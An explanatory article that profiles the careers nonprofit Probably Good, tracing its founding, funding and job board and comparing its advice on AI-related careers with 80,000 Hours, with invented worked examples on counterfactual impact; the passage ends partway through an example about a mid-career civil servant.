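# Probably Good's advice on having an impact on AI outside effective altruism organisations

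## What is Probably Good, and why was it founded when 80,000 Hours already existed?

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Two brothers, Omer and Sella Nevo, announced it in November 2020. It came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good. The movement already had a larger and better-known careers service, 80,000 Hours, which had been running for nine years.

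Effective altruists use the term "cause area" for a broad problem that a career or donation can address, such as global health, animal welfare, climate change or the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. They disagree about which cause areas deserve the most attention, and much of the disagreement is philosophical. People who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, tend to focus on AI and the prevention of engineered pandemics. People who give more weight to those alive today more often choose global health.

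Career advice in this tradition is based on how much good a job would do and what would happen if the person didn't take it. Someone who takes a job that an equally able person would have filled changes fairly little. Effective altruists call the difference a person makes compared with that alternative their counterfactual impact. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking suggests estimating it roughly by imagining a world in which you had never existed and comparing it with the present one.

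Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It was called High Impact Careers for its first year or so; its present name is roughly the number of hours in a working life. Early on, its staff strongly emphasised earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From about 2015 they turned towards direct work on problems, especially through research, advocacy and policy. They rank the world's problems and base their career recommendations partly on that ranking. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), it has 50 staff, who write articles, make a podcast and videos, run a job board, advise people one to one and headhunt for employers. The update also announced a new edition of its career guide with two added chapters on AI, which the organisation regards as the most pressing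 issue facing society.

### What makes an organisation an "EA organisation"

People use the phrase "EA organisation" loosely, which causes confusion about what working outside one would involve. In the strict sense, an EA organisation is one that members of the EA movement founded as part of the movement, or one that identifies with it. *"EA" is too vague* (Agarwalla, 2023) includes the leaders' own identification with EA in its criteria. 80,000 Hours clearly qualifies, and the EA Forum lists it as an "EA-related" organisation, alongside others such as Ambitious Impact, which helps to start new charities.

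Funding is a weaker tie to the movement. A university laboratory can accept a grant from a foundation with EA sympathies and remain an ordinary laboratory whose director has no interest in EA. Employing people from the movement is a weaker tie still. When Sella Nevo launched Probably Good, he headed both Google's Flood Forecasting Initiative and the board of Effective Altruism Israel, but that did not make Google an EA organisation. His brother and co-founder had sold his startup to Il Makiage and was a vice-president there. Both founders therefore had jobs at mainstream companies while they built EA nonprofits. Someone who decides to work outside EA organisations may still have EA colleagues or a salary paid by an EA-minded funder.

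### The gap in the advice

By 2020, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its focus. That April, Todd (2020) explained in *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)* how its staff divided their effort. More than half went to English speakers aged 20 to 35 who had perhaps a 5% chance or better of succeeding in one of the "priority paths", the careers the organisation most wanted people to enter. About 30% went to other ways of tackling its priority problems, including AI, and to problems that might join that list. The remaining 20% covered a wider range of roles and causes.

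This left out many people. Todd mentioned people over 35 or under 20, people who wanted advice in another language or for a country outside the US and UK, and people who wanted to donate or campaign without changing jobs. Global health and factory farming were not among the priority paths either. Capacity was part of the reason, since advising each person took three to four hours of staff time and the advisers could speak to only about a fifth of applicants. But Todd gave more weight to another reason, telling a critic in the comments that broader coverage would move effort into areas where 80,000 Hours expected far less impact.

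The critic, a former organiser of EA community groups, wanted the service to be impartial between causes, and pointed out that civil servants have political views and still give ministers impartial advice. The point had some force because, by Todd's account, 80,000 Hours had become the most common way for people to discover effective altruism and get involved. Todd replied that a version of 80,000 Hours that didn't rank causes would lose one of the most informative parts of its advice. He would rather see people who prioritised global poverty run the careers advice on global poverty, with other specialists doing the same for their own causes. Some specialists were already doing this. Three days after Todd's post, *What career advice gaps are you trying to fill?* (Agarwalla, 2020) asked who was working on what, and one answer described Animal Advocacy Careers, a new nonprofit for people who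 want to work on behalf of animals.

The Nevos instead wanted one generalist service for people with many different priorities. They had given career advice locally for several years and had felt for a while that the movement needed such a service. After 80,000 Hours published a post on the gaps in careers advice (almost certainly Todd's), they asked its staff how a new organisation could fill some of those gaps. They then spent a few months planning, writing and interviewing experts. The EA Forum's *Probably Good* page dates Omer Nevo's announcement to 6 November 2020.

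In that announcement, Probably Good's founders described the new service as complementary to 80,000 Hours. They would help capable people whose interests lay outside 80,000 Hours' focus, and would refer others to 80,000 Hours or a specialist such as Animal Advocacy Careers if they fitted better there. They thought Probably Good might become a kind of "router", helping people with their first decisions and then connecting them to experts in a particular field.

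In a planning document from the same period, the founders of Probably Good listed the areas where they thought advice was thin: global poverty and health, much of animal welfare, climate change, mental health and scientific research. AI is not on the list. They thought 80,000 Hours already gave fairly good advice to people focused on the long-term future and on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects). A shortage of advice about AI was therefore not the reason they started Probably Good.

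Part of the gap was outdated career profiles. 80,000 Hours had profiled many careers over the years, but it stopped updating a good number of the profiles as it focused on its priority paths. People kept reading the old pages, some of which now opened with a warning that they were out of date. In its short-term plans, Probably Good proposed to revise them, partly so that readers who had nothing better would not act on outdated advice.

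The founders were interested in mainstream employers from the start. In the announcement, they promised guidance for people in particular careers, regions and circumstances, and gave "making an impact from within a large corporation" as one of several examples. In their short-term plans, they proposed a guide on how to bring about change from that position. They did not argue in either document that a corporation is a better place to do good than an EA nonprofit. They thought many people would spend their careers in such companies and could use advice on what to do there.

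When Probably Good launched a fuller version of its website in October 2021, its founders wrote that the vast majority of people would still do better to start with 80,000 Hours. They recommended their own site as a first introduction only where there was a specific reason to hesitate about 80,000 Hours, such as a reader's aversion to longtermism.

### Three founding principles

The announcement committed Probably Good to optimising for impact, to agnosticism and to an experimental approach. The first is a standard principle of effective altruism. The founders wrote that they should never be content with "just doing good", and should use evidence and careful analysis to find out how their own work and the careers they recommended could do the most good.

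Agnosticism distinguished the project. People who all want to do the most good can still hold different moral views and interpret uncertain evidence differently. The founders said that where a recommendation depends on such judgements, they would try to point out which assumptions make a career promising and which do not.

This is fairly demanding for an adviser. Suppose a software engineer wants to know whether to leave a medical technology company for a job in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The answer depends on how likely she thinks such harm is and how much she cares about future generations compared with today's patients. An adviser with a settled ranking of causes can simply recommend the move. An agnostic adviser has to explain that the case for moving depends on her views on those two questions, and then help her work out what they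 are. The resulting advice is conditional, and she has to do some of the weighing herself. Todd's objection applies here, because a reader who wanted a ranking doesn't get one. But the engineer is less likely to build a career on a premise she would have rejected if someone had pointed it out.

The founders did not intend to be agnostic about questions with well-established empirical evidence, or about views on which the relevant profession or academic community agrees. An adviser therefore need not treat every career as equally good, or go along with a client who has the facts wrong. But this boundary is hard to draw. Somebody must decide which disputes are still open, and a small team must decide which causes to write about first. Both decisions involve the kind of judgement that agnosticism was supposed to limit. The founders seem to have anticipated this problem, since the open questions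 in their announcement included how to define and maintain a consistent agnostic worldview.

The founders called their approach experimental because they did not know whether the project would work, and they planned to criticise their own strategies and abandon those that failed. The broad intended audience was part of the experiment. They hoped to learn where demand was unmet by offering something preliminary in several areas, and they left open the possibility of specialising later.

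The name "Probably Good" gave readers some notice of this uncertainty. Several commenters disliked it, but the organisation kept it. One wrote, in a comment that got 75 upvotes, that it sounded like "a lack of ambition". Omer Nevo conceded that the risk was real, but he worried more about people following the advice with too little thought. He said that 80,000 Hours had stated its own uncertainty clearly and repeatedly without getting the effect it wanted, and that when advising people he had found it very hard to lower their expectations half an hour into a conversation.

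### A new service inside the movement

Even so, Probably Good has ties to effective altruism. The Nevos had also founded Effective Altruism Israel. When they announced the first version of the website in March 2021, Probably Good's founders gave their long-term goal as "EA-aligned career advice" for people of diverse views and backgrounds. They also listed directing more people towards the effective altruism community as one of the ways the project would do good.

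The planning document on impact complicates the claim to agnosticism. The founders hoped that people who disagreed with common EA views would take part in the community and "have a chance to consider their views over time". They thought some people would eventually suit the top priority paths but were not ready yet, perhaps because they were attached to a single cause such as climate change. An easier first step might bring them closer, which the founders called a "foot in the door" approach. Their neutrality between causes was partly a means of recruitment, which matters when weighing the advice. However, they published this hope openly, and an adviser can give someone honest advice on her own terms while hoping that she will change her mind later.

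Probably Good's funding has come largely from effective altruism circles. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA work now called Coefficient Giving, has made four grants to the organisation. Sella Nevo announced the first, meant to last 18 months, in April 2022, along with the organisation's first two employees, a researcher and a copywriter. Open Philanthropy's grants list gives the amount as $300,000, followed by $455,800 in 2023 and $250,000 in May 2024. According to Good Ventures' *Probably Good — General Support (2024)*, Open Philanthropy recommended a fourth grant of $2 million over two years in September 2024. The four grants total just over $3 million, about two-thirds of it from the last one.

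Probably Good changed its leadership at about the same time. In April 2024 it had advertised for a chief executive, explaining that a shortage of management capacity was holding back its work. Probably Good (2026), in *We grew ~10x last year*, reports that the Nevos then moved to a newly established board and, after an extensive search, chose Itamar, the former head of growth, as executive director. Probably Good kept its ties to effective altruism. In December 2024 its advertisement for a *Groups and/or Advising Lead* asked for familiarity with the movement's main organisations and viewpoints, and ideally for connections in the community. The job included running workshops with EA and university groups. Probably Good is an EA organisation in its founding, funding and staffing, though it advises people on work well beyond the movement.

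Probably Good's mission statement has softened slightly since 2020, when its stated aim was to help people do as much good as possible. The current version refers to careers that are good for the people in them and for the world, and does not mention effective altruism. The 2024 advertisement asked applicants to share a mission that balances scale against personal fit, meaning how well a person is likely to do in a given job.

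Probably Good's current services are close to what its founders planned. Its website has a career guide, career profiles and overviews of cause areas. It started a newsletter in January 2024 and a public job board that May. One-to-one advising opened officially in May 2023, but the staff later stopped it, rebuilt it almost from scratch, and reopened it in April 2025, hiring two advisers. They also tried headhunting for employers and running workshops, but paused both because the advisers had been doing them in their spare hours. When a reader asked in May 2026 how Probably Good differed from 80,000 Hours and similar services, it replied that it was broader in the causes it covered, the people it helped and the services it provided. An adviser might discuss several causes with someone who wanted a wide view, then refer them to a specialist organisation, much as the founders had imagined in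 2020.

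## How does Probably Good judge a job, and what does it offer someone who wants to work on AI?

Probably Good's job board shows its approach most clearly, because staff must decide which vacancies are worth listing. Software gathers the advertisements, and a person then checks them against the organisation's inclusion criteria, according to *Job Board Support Contractor*, Probably Good's advertisement for help with the checking.

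In August 2023, before it had its own job board, Probably Good published a list of job boards run by others. The list included boards for the civil service, international nonprofits and technology jobs. Probably Good warned that it did not endorse every job on these boards, so readers had to judge for themselves which ones mattered.

Probably Good began sorting jobs itself when it launched its own board in May 2024. It wanted to reach people who were keen to do good but might not know about EA, and who might otherwise search general nonprofit boards that don't try to prioritise jobs by impact. It promised opportunities that met "a high standard of impact". It also wanted to help people who couldn't move, had family responsibilities or needed a certain salary. Global health and development was a major focus at this stage, and AI was not the priority. The staff expected to build up the board's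 coverage of climate change, mental health and aid policy over time.

### A larger board and a narrower filter

The job board has grown quickly. In October 2025, Probably Good's *We're scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles* reported more than 800 roles, about three times the original number. The staff were deliberately adding causes, regions and employers that they thought got too little attention in EA. They believed many good jobs were going unnoticed, which hurt both employers and applicants. *Probably Good's Quick takes* (Probably Good, 2026) reported that the total passed 1,200 in January 2026 and 1,600 by the end of May.

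In *Launching a massively improved version of our job board*, Probably Good (2026) counted well over 100,000 clicks on roles on its larger board in the preceding 12 months, more than five times as many as in the year before. Clicks measure interest, though, and most people who click on an advertisement won't get the job.

Probably Good's job board grew sixfold in two years. The organisation's announcements do not give enough detail to tell how much of this growth came from finding good jobs that others missed and how much from accepting weaker ones. Since January 2026, users have been able to filter the board for "highlighted" roles, which the staff are more confident will have an impact.

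In a comment on *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*, a July 2026 post by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Probably Good said that about 20% of the roles on its own board were highlighted. If the same share applied to the 1,600 roles listed in late May, roughly 320 were highlighted and 1,280 were not. This estimate is approximate because the percentage and the total are from two months apart.

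Probably Good recommended the filter to people who mainly want "more traditional EA roles", and said that CEA's board already included most of the highlighted roles. CEA described Probably Good's definition of an impactful role as broader than its own. Someone looking beyond EA organisations will therefore probably find much of what sets the board apart among the other 1,280 roles, for which Probably Good offers less assurance.

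The lack of a highlight is weak evidence against a job. Probably Good also calls the feature a "highlighted orgs" filter, which suggests that its staff highlight employers they trust rather than assess each vacancy. If so, an influential job in an ordinary government department could easily lack one.

### Four things to ask about a role

Probably Good published SELF, a method for judging individual jobs, in July 2022 as part of its career guide. The name comes from the method's four parts: problem significance, method efficacy, role leverage and personal fit. Probably Good acknowledged that the method was hardly new and drew on work by 80,000 Hours and others in effective altruism. It was trying to make that thinking usable by people who had never come across the movement.

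For a government post drafting safety standards for AI systems, problem significance is how much harm AI could do if nobody tried to prevent it. Method efficacy is how much these standards would reduce that harm, which depends on whether companies would follow them. Role leverage is how much the person in the post could affect the result. One official may choose what the standards require while a colleague formats the documents. Personal fit is how well the applicant would do the work.

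It makes sense to think of the four factors as multiplied together, because a job that scores very low on any one of them will have little impact. A brilliant official working on a serious problem achieves little if companies ignore the standards. The employer's connection to EA is not one of the four factors. It might be evidence about some of them, since an AI safety nonprofit is more likely than a ministry to have chosen its projects for their impact, but a good ministry job can still have more impact.

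Readers have to supply most of the values themselves. When asked on the EA Forum in April 2024 how its advice differed from 80,000 Hours', Probably Good said it gave more weight to uncertainty about morals and evidence, and so focused more on tools for making decisions than on final conclusions. It was founded on this agnosticism and applies it to individual jobs too. The approach suits readers who know a field well. But a newcomer to AI policy may have little idea whether a given standard would work, so the highlighted filter is probably more useful to her than the method.

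### Why look at the other 80%?

In July 2026, an organiser of an EA group in Cambridge told Probably Good that he struggled to see why he would send people to its job board if CEA's board had most of the highlighted roles, unless they wanted jobs that were less likely to be impactful by EA standards. Probably Good replied that there were "tons of impactful roles" outside the highlighted set, and that it had designed its board mainly for people who would consider both highlighted and other roles. It expected that considering both would be right for many people once they took account of fit, absorbency and counterfactual impact.

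The reply named those three considerations without explaining them, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct.

Fit varies a lot between jobs that look similar from outside. Someone who has spent ten years buying software for hospitals might be excellent at setting the terms on which a government buys AI systems, but mediocre at writing research papers for a nonprofit. Her fit affects both how much she would achieve in each job and her chance of getting it. Probably Good similarly tells people whom employers reject as overqualified that a hiring manager may doubt that a senior person has recent hands-on experience or will stay long in a junior post.

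Absorbency is how many more people a field or type of job can take on and use well. It matters more to an adviser than to any one applicant, because a small nonprofit with one vacancy will hire one person however many readers Probably Good sends to it. If a government is recruiting 20 people to work on AI, the same advice can help 20 readers.

Counterfactual impact depends on who would do the job otherwise. A famous AI safety nonprofit may have several excellent applicants, so the person it hires may be only slightly better than the runner-up. A less visible post in a ministry may attract few people who understand AI, so a good applicant could make a larger difference. But in highly specialised research, the best applicant may be far better than the second best, however many people apply.

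### A worked example

Suppose a policy analyst has time for one serious application, either for a sought-after job at an AI safety nonprofit or for a government job on AI. The numbers below are invented, and the units of value are arbitrary.

| | AI safety nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's work if she does the job | 100 | 50 |
| Value if the next-best applicant does it | 80 | 35 |
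| Difference she makes if she gets the job | 20 | 15 |
| Her chance of getting it | 10% | 20% |
| Expected difference from applying | 2 | 3 |

She should apply for the government post. She would achieve 20 units more than the next-best applicant at the nonprofit and 15 more in government, but her chances of getting the jobs are 10% and 20%, so the expected gains are 2 and 3 units. If she ignored the next-best applicant, the two options would tie at 10 units, because the nonprofit's work is worth twice as much (100 units rather than 50) but she is half as likely to get the job.

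The answer depends heavily on how good the nonprofit's runner-up is. If that person would produce 60 units instead of 80, the analyst's advantage there doubles to 40 and her expected difference rises to 4, which makes the nonprofit the better choice. The two options are equal when the runner-up would produce 70. The analyst will rarely know how much the runner-up would produce, but she could ask the nonprofit how hard similar posts have been to fill.

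A better chance at the nonprofit would also reverse the result. With the other numbers as in the table, anything above 15% is enough.

Her confidence in the government post also matters, which is why the highlighted filter is relevant. Suppose there is an even chance that ministers will ignore the whole team, in which case nobody in the post would achieve anything. Her expected advantage there falls from 15 to 7.5, and the value of applying falls from 3 to 1.5, below the nonprofit's 2. A job the staff are less sure about can still be the better choice, but her estimate of its value has to account for that doubt.

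Suppose instead that she applied for both posts and has two offers. Her chances of getting the jobs no longer matter, and the nonprofit job is better, at 20 against 15. The government post can therefore be the better one to apply for when application time is scarce, even if the nonprofit job is the better offer to accept. Someone with time to apply for both should usually do so.

The table leaves out what the runner-up for each job does next. If the nonprofit's runner-up would do other AI safety work worth 15 units that nobody else would have done, while the government's runner-up would return to unrelated work, the nonprofit's total rises to 35 units and its expected value to 3.5, which puts it ahead again.

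Absorbency matters when many people follow the same advice. Suppose 100 readers, each as able as the analyst, are choosing between one vacancy at the nonprofit and 20 in government. If they all apply to the nonprofit, one gets the job and the group adds 20 units. If they all apply to government and fill the 20 posts, the group adds 300. An adviser with a large audience therefore has a reason to list many government jobs even if she thinks the nonprofit's work is better.

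None of this helps much if the best jobs are far more valuable than the rest. If the nonprofit's work were ten times as valuable, the analyst would produce 1,000 units there and the runner-up 800, so applying would be worth 20 units, compared with 3 for applying to the government. A reader who believes that differences of this size are common should concentrate on the jobs she thinks are best, even if she is unlikely to get them. The case for the other 80% is strongest for someone who thinks the differences are smaller, or who has a particular advantage in one of the less obvious jobs. Probably Good has not published an estimate of how its highlighted roles compare in value with the others.

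### Policy careers and AI employers

Probably Good's *From biosecurity to mental health* (April 2025) announced an introduction to AI safety and a profile of opportunities in AI safety and governance, alongside new overviews of biosecurity, mental health and economic growth. AI governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used. Probably Good is a generalist service, and it still refers people interested mainly in AI safety and policy to 80,000 Hours' job board.

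The guide most relevant to work outside EA organisations is *An introductory guide to policy careers* (Probably Good, 2025), published that December. It argues that policy is likely to be worth considering and gives examples from several cause areas. It also describes the roles and types of organisation in policy work, explains how geography and nationality may affect which areas are promising, and suggests how readers can test their fit and enter the field. It is meant for people who have heard that policy is a good career but don't know what the work is like.

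Nationality can rule out a job before its impact is considered. Most federal jobs in US AI policy require American citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. If the analyst in the example were a Canadian applying for such a job, her 20% chance would fall to zero. Many of these roles are also partisan, so an applicant's chances depend on which party is in power.

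80,000 Hours considers these government roles more likely than most other governance paths to do accidental harm, a risk that the worked example omits, so a year's work can have negative value. It also warns that an official may never learn whether a policy she helped enact was beneficial. But it thinks implementing ideas is often a bigger bottleneck than having them, and people inside government are the ones who can implement them.

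Someone who wants to influence AI from outside an EA nonprofit could apply to a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. They could also apply to a developer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or to the chipmaker Nvidia, which supplies the hardware for many AI systems. Among think tanks, 80,000 Hours' *Think tank research*, an older profile, picked out the Center for a New American Security in Washington and Harvard's Belfer Center for their work on long-term AI policy. These are examples of possible employers. Probably Good's announcements about its job board do not list its AI employers or give the number of the 1,600 roles that concern AI.

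Applicants to mainstream employers may also need to read job advertisements less literally. In February 2026 Probably Good advised people not to rule themselves out because they fell a little short of the listed experience. It said employers often treat "essential" criteria as a wish list, and that EA organisations are much better at admitting this. It suggested that people without experience show their skills through internships, volunteering, courses or their own projects, such as a research paper. One reader objected that the bank Capital One has a policy of not selecting candidates who lack the basic qualifications, and asked whether there was any evidence on how often employers make exceptions. Probably Good had offered none. It is sensible for applicants for AI jobs to treat "three years' experience" as flexible but a citizenship rule as strict.

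### Problems from advanced AI beyond safety

In May 2026 Probably Good published an article on problems that advanced AI could cause beyond the familiar safety risks. It starts from the view that AI systems matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade". Much of the material comes from Forethought, a research organisation that has written extensively on these problems. Probably Good summarised four of the problems and said the article also suggests relevant careers and organisations.

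The first is a sharp acceleration in technology. The article compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial, like vaccines, but some are very dangerous, like engineered pathogens, and nobody can be sure which kind a ball is until it is out. Rapid progress driven by AI would be like tipping the urn over, so that thousands of balls spill out too quickly for people to assess each one. The comparison assumes that people's ability to assess new technologies will grow more slowly than the number of new technologies. But AI might speed up testing as well as invention, and someone who could help that happen would have a good reason to work on it.

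The second problem is that people and institutions may come to rely on AI for information, which could change how they form beliefs. The third is lock-in, where AI lets a group or institution entrench its power or values so firmly that later generations cannot easily change them. The fourth is whether AI systems could be sentient and what people would owe them if they were. The article gives reasons why now may be an especially important time to consider this question.

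These problems widen the range of useful jobs. A biosecurity specialist could work on the first, and someone who studies news and public opinion could work on the second, without becoming AI safety researchers.

Some of this overlaps with an earlier profile that was not specifically about AI, *Driving change through broad societal improvements* (Probably Good, 2025). The profile covers misinformation and the quality of public institutions, including how well governments and regulators recognise important problems and make informed decisions. Probably Good expects work in this area to be less tractable than most on average, meaning that extra effort achieves less, and less neglected, meaning that more people are already doing it. It recommends the area mainly to people with strong personal fit and a high tolerance for uncertainty, and advises them to look for unusually promising openings within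 it.

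## How does its advice on AI careers differ from that of 80,000 Hours?

Both organisations send people to jobs outside the EA movement. Conor Barnes, who works on the 80,000 Hours job board, has told job-seekers that almost all impactful roles are outside EA organisations, and that the world needs many more people working on catastrophic risks, animal welfare and global health, whether or not EA organisations are hiring. In *AMA*, a question session with careers advisers in July 2025, a Probably Good adviser answered a question about people without formal qualifications by saying that "EA jobs" were not the only way to have an impact.

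80,000 Hours' written advice fits what Barnes said. Its profile of the UK civil service, *Policy-oriented government jobs*, opens with a general argument for working in government. Its review of US government careers counts a job at an AI company as one way to gain the expertise that government employers want. 80,000 Hours gives its most detailed advice on employers outside the movement in *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide first published in November 2025 and updated in 2026.

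### Where 80,000 Hours sends people in US AI policy

80,000 Hours offers five heuristics for choosing where to work:

1. Build career capital early, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make a person more useful later. An intern in Congress may spend much of her time answering phones and won't specialise in AI, but she will learn how policymaking works and meet people who can help her.
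2. Work backwards from the most important issues. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse of AI might work on liability rules for AI companies. Someone more worried about AI systems taking control might try to make companies test powerful systems before deploying them.
3. Look for levers of influence. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a legal one, since it controls US exports of advanced AI chips. White House offices can't pass laws, but they can steer the agencies.
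4. Prepare for policy windows, the short periods when large changes become possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone who only starts learning about an issue at that point may be too late.
5. Consider personal fit. Congress suits people who enjoy fast, political work and can tolerate long hours. Federal agencies more often reward technical expertise and an ability to get through bureaucracy.

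It then gives its best guesses at the five most promising kinds of institution.

| Institution | Why it matters for AI | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Office of the President | Sets priorities across government and can respond to a crisis within hours | Short, intense jobs; small offices that depend mostly on persuasion |
| Federal departments and agencies | Enforce rules, control chip exports, test AI models and spend large budgets | Slow hiring and cautious cultures |
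| Congress | Passes national laws and sets the budget | Few stand-alone bills pass, and almost every job is partisan |
| State governments | Often move faster than Congress, and companies may follow a large state's rules nationwide | Congress can often override state laws |
| Think tanks and advocacy organisations | Supply government with ideas and staff | No formal power, and influence that comes and goes |

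Four of the five are parts of government. 80,000 Hours also gives detailed advice on each. In Congress, for example, it would usually choose the Senate over the House, a committee over a single member's office, and the majority party over the minority. It names California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington as the most promising states. State jobs are easier to get than federal ones, but federal action could block the state AI laws they work on. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate then removed by 99 votes to 1, and an executive order that December threatened state laws again.

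80,000 Hours promoted the guide in a newsletter bluntly titled *Many AI policy careers won't matter*. The text is milder than the title. It says that the policy world is huge and that some roles are much more promising than others, but doesn't estimate how many careers won't matter. The warning is most obviously true of think tanks. 80,000 Hours quotes Andrew Selee, a former think tank executive, who thought most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged by whether governments adopted their policies. Even so, 80,000 Hours recommends junior think tank jobs for the skills and contacts they provide.

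Someone already committed to US AI policy can use advice this specific straight away, whereas Probably Good's policy guide is for beginners.

### One cause or many

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it used to put more work into other causes. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what humans can. Its staff thought that companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, and that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were in place.

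After the change, the staff would do little or no research on careers in causes unrelated to AI, and non-AI jobs would have to meet a higher standard to appear on the job board. The staff would keep older articles on other causes online but promote them less. Research had to narrow more than the job board because writing a new article on another cause would mean giving up one about AI, while listing another non-AI job took little effort.

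80,000 Hours called the new strategy a bet that might not pay off, and said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI. Its home page, *We'll help you find a role that shapes the future*, still lists factory farming among the five most pressing problems, alongside engineered pandemics, war between great powers and two problems caused by AI. But the page offers one-to-one advice specifically to people interested in helping advanced AI go well.

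Its idea of AI work is broad. Staff ask how much a project would help AI go well, rather than how much it has to do with AI. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd said people too often assume AI risk needs only technical researchers. He mentioned the concentration of power, defences against pandemics and the legal questions that sentient AI would raise. He also said organisations working on these problems were short of people who could run an office, hire staff or talk to the press.

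A biosecurity specialist or an accountant could therefore get useful advice from 80,000 Hours, as long as she wants to help with the effects of AI. Probably Good doesn't require a connection to AI. When it launched its job board, it told a commenter on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours listed more jobs in longtermist causes, but that its own board already listed more in global health. Probably Good's advice is broader but covers AI in less depth. In April 2024, it acknowledged that 80,000 Hours had specialised more in longtermist causes, though Probably Good supported work on them too.

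### Conclusions and tools

Probably Good also says the two organisations differ in how firmly they tell people what to do. In 2023 it said the most significant difference in its approach to careers advice was that it was "a lot more uncertain about things". This affected its recommendations, its conversations with advisees and the careers it was willing to consider. In 2024, when it explained why it preferred tools to conclusions, it also mentioned worldview diversification, which means spreading effort across several moral outlooks instead of relying on one.

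The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. The five heuristics for US policy are also methods, and 80,000 Hours calls its ranking of problems a best guess that readers should think through for themselves. Probably Good also reaches conclusions. In February 2026 it called the welfare of farmed animals "one of the most important cause areas out there", and its staff choose which roles to highlight on the job board.

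Probably Good and 80,000 Hours differ mostly on how to choose a problem to work on. 80,000 Hours says this choice is probably the largest factor in how much difference a person makes, so it begins by ranking problems. Probably Good leaves more of the choice to the reader. If 80,000 Hours is right about how much the problem matters, Probably Good is holding back guidance on the decision where advice could help most. But if 80,000 Hours has the ranking wrong, many of its readers will make the same mistake.

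### How much time is left for career capital

The two organisations' forecasts are closer than their advice. Like Probably Good, 80,000 Hours treats human-level AI within ten years as a real possibility.

Probably Good and 80,000 Hours differ in how they use the forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In the comments on CEA's July 2026 post about its own job board, Barnes wrote that the 80,000 Hours board is for people who want the best opportunities "in light of expecting transformative AI in the coming years". Barnes said that people without a firm view on when it will arrive would find more variety on other boards. Probably Good explained its own board in the same discussion and didn't mention timing.

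The value of training depends on how much longer work on AI can make a difference. Suppose a woman's work can make a difference for T more years. She could start now and have one unit of impact a year, or train for d years and then have m units a year. Training is better if m(T − d) > T, or T > md/(m − 1). A two-year master's degree that doubled her yearly impact would be better than starting now if she had more than four years left. A six-year PhD that doubled it would be better only if she had more than 12 years left, and one that tripled it only if she had more than nine.

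These figures are invented, but they help explain 80,000 Hours' advice. For people who expect the most important AI policy decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours recommends a short or part-time master's degree over a PhD or a full law degree. It also suggests fellowships such as Horizon and TechCongress, which can get people into policy work quickly, and jobs in Congress, where a bachelor's degree is often enough.

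The formula assumes that each year counts equally, which may be wrong. 80,000 Hours expects the most pivotal moments to come when someone first deploys systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures. If nearly all of a person's influence depends on where she is working at that point, several years of preparation could be worthwhile as long as she finishes in time, but she doesn't know when that will be.

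80,000 Hours still sees some value in slower preparation. In a footnote to its policy guide, it says that some investment in career capital is often worthwhile unless a person is highly confident that AGI will arrive very soon (for example, in 2027 or earlier). Barnes said that its job board includes roles chosen for the career capital they provide. However, 80,000 Hours also thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy.

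Todd makes a similar argument in his interview with Qureshi. He describes three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades, and argues that not everyone needs to plan for the earliest. A recent graduate has much less influence today than a senior government official, so the graduate might do more good by preparing for a later date, while the official has less reason to wait.

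### Which jobs each board lists

It is harder to say which organisation is stricter. 80,000 Hours has raised its standard for jobs that aren't about AI, while Probably Good lists many jobs without highlighting them.

This doesn't show that Probably Good is less careful about AI jobs in particular. In its July 2026 exchange with the Cambridge organiser, it said the reason to use the 80,000 Hours board was its clear focus on AI safety and policy, rather than stricter selection. The 80,000 Hours board can also list a job because it prepares someone for a better one later. Nobody in the discussion compared how many AI jobs each board turns down.

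The organiser found it awkward to recommend several job boards in one conversation. Barnes sympathised, but was glad to have multiple strong boards with different philosophies. The choice of recommendation matters because many people look at only one board. CEA found that 48% of visitors to its board weren't using other popular boards, such as those of 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, to find EA roles.

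### Who gets sent to 80,000 Hours

Probably Good has narrowed the group of people it sends to 80,000 Hours. In October 2021 Probably Good thought 80,000 Hours was the better place to start for nearly everyone, and called its comprehensiveness, quality and effectiveness unparalleled. By April 2024 Probably Good mainly referred people who already strongly endorsed longtermism, especially those who wanted to follow one of 80,000 Hours' top priority paths. In July 2026 it recommended the 80,000 Hours job board to people interested primarily in AI safety and policy.

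These statements are about slightly different questions, since the 2021 one was about which website a newcomer should read first and the 2026 one was about job boards. But the change between them makes sense, because by 2026 Probably Good had far more to offer and 80,000 Hours had given up much of its work on other causes. When 80,000 Hours announced its move away from other causes, it said it was glad that Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already existed.

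Probably Good's staff still defer to 80,000 Hours on AI itself. In the 2025 question session, the Probably Good adviser expected AI to make some qualifications much less valuable and others more valuable, and referred readers to an article by Todd for which ones. Someone who has already decided to work on AI safety or policy therefore gets the same answer from both organisations about where to look for jobs, and the choice of adviser matters more for someone who hasn't decided.

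### Advice for a mid-career civil servant

Take a 42-year-old American who has spent 15 years at the Department of Energy and now leads a team that protects the power grid. She is interested in AI but isn't sure it deserves priority over climate change.

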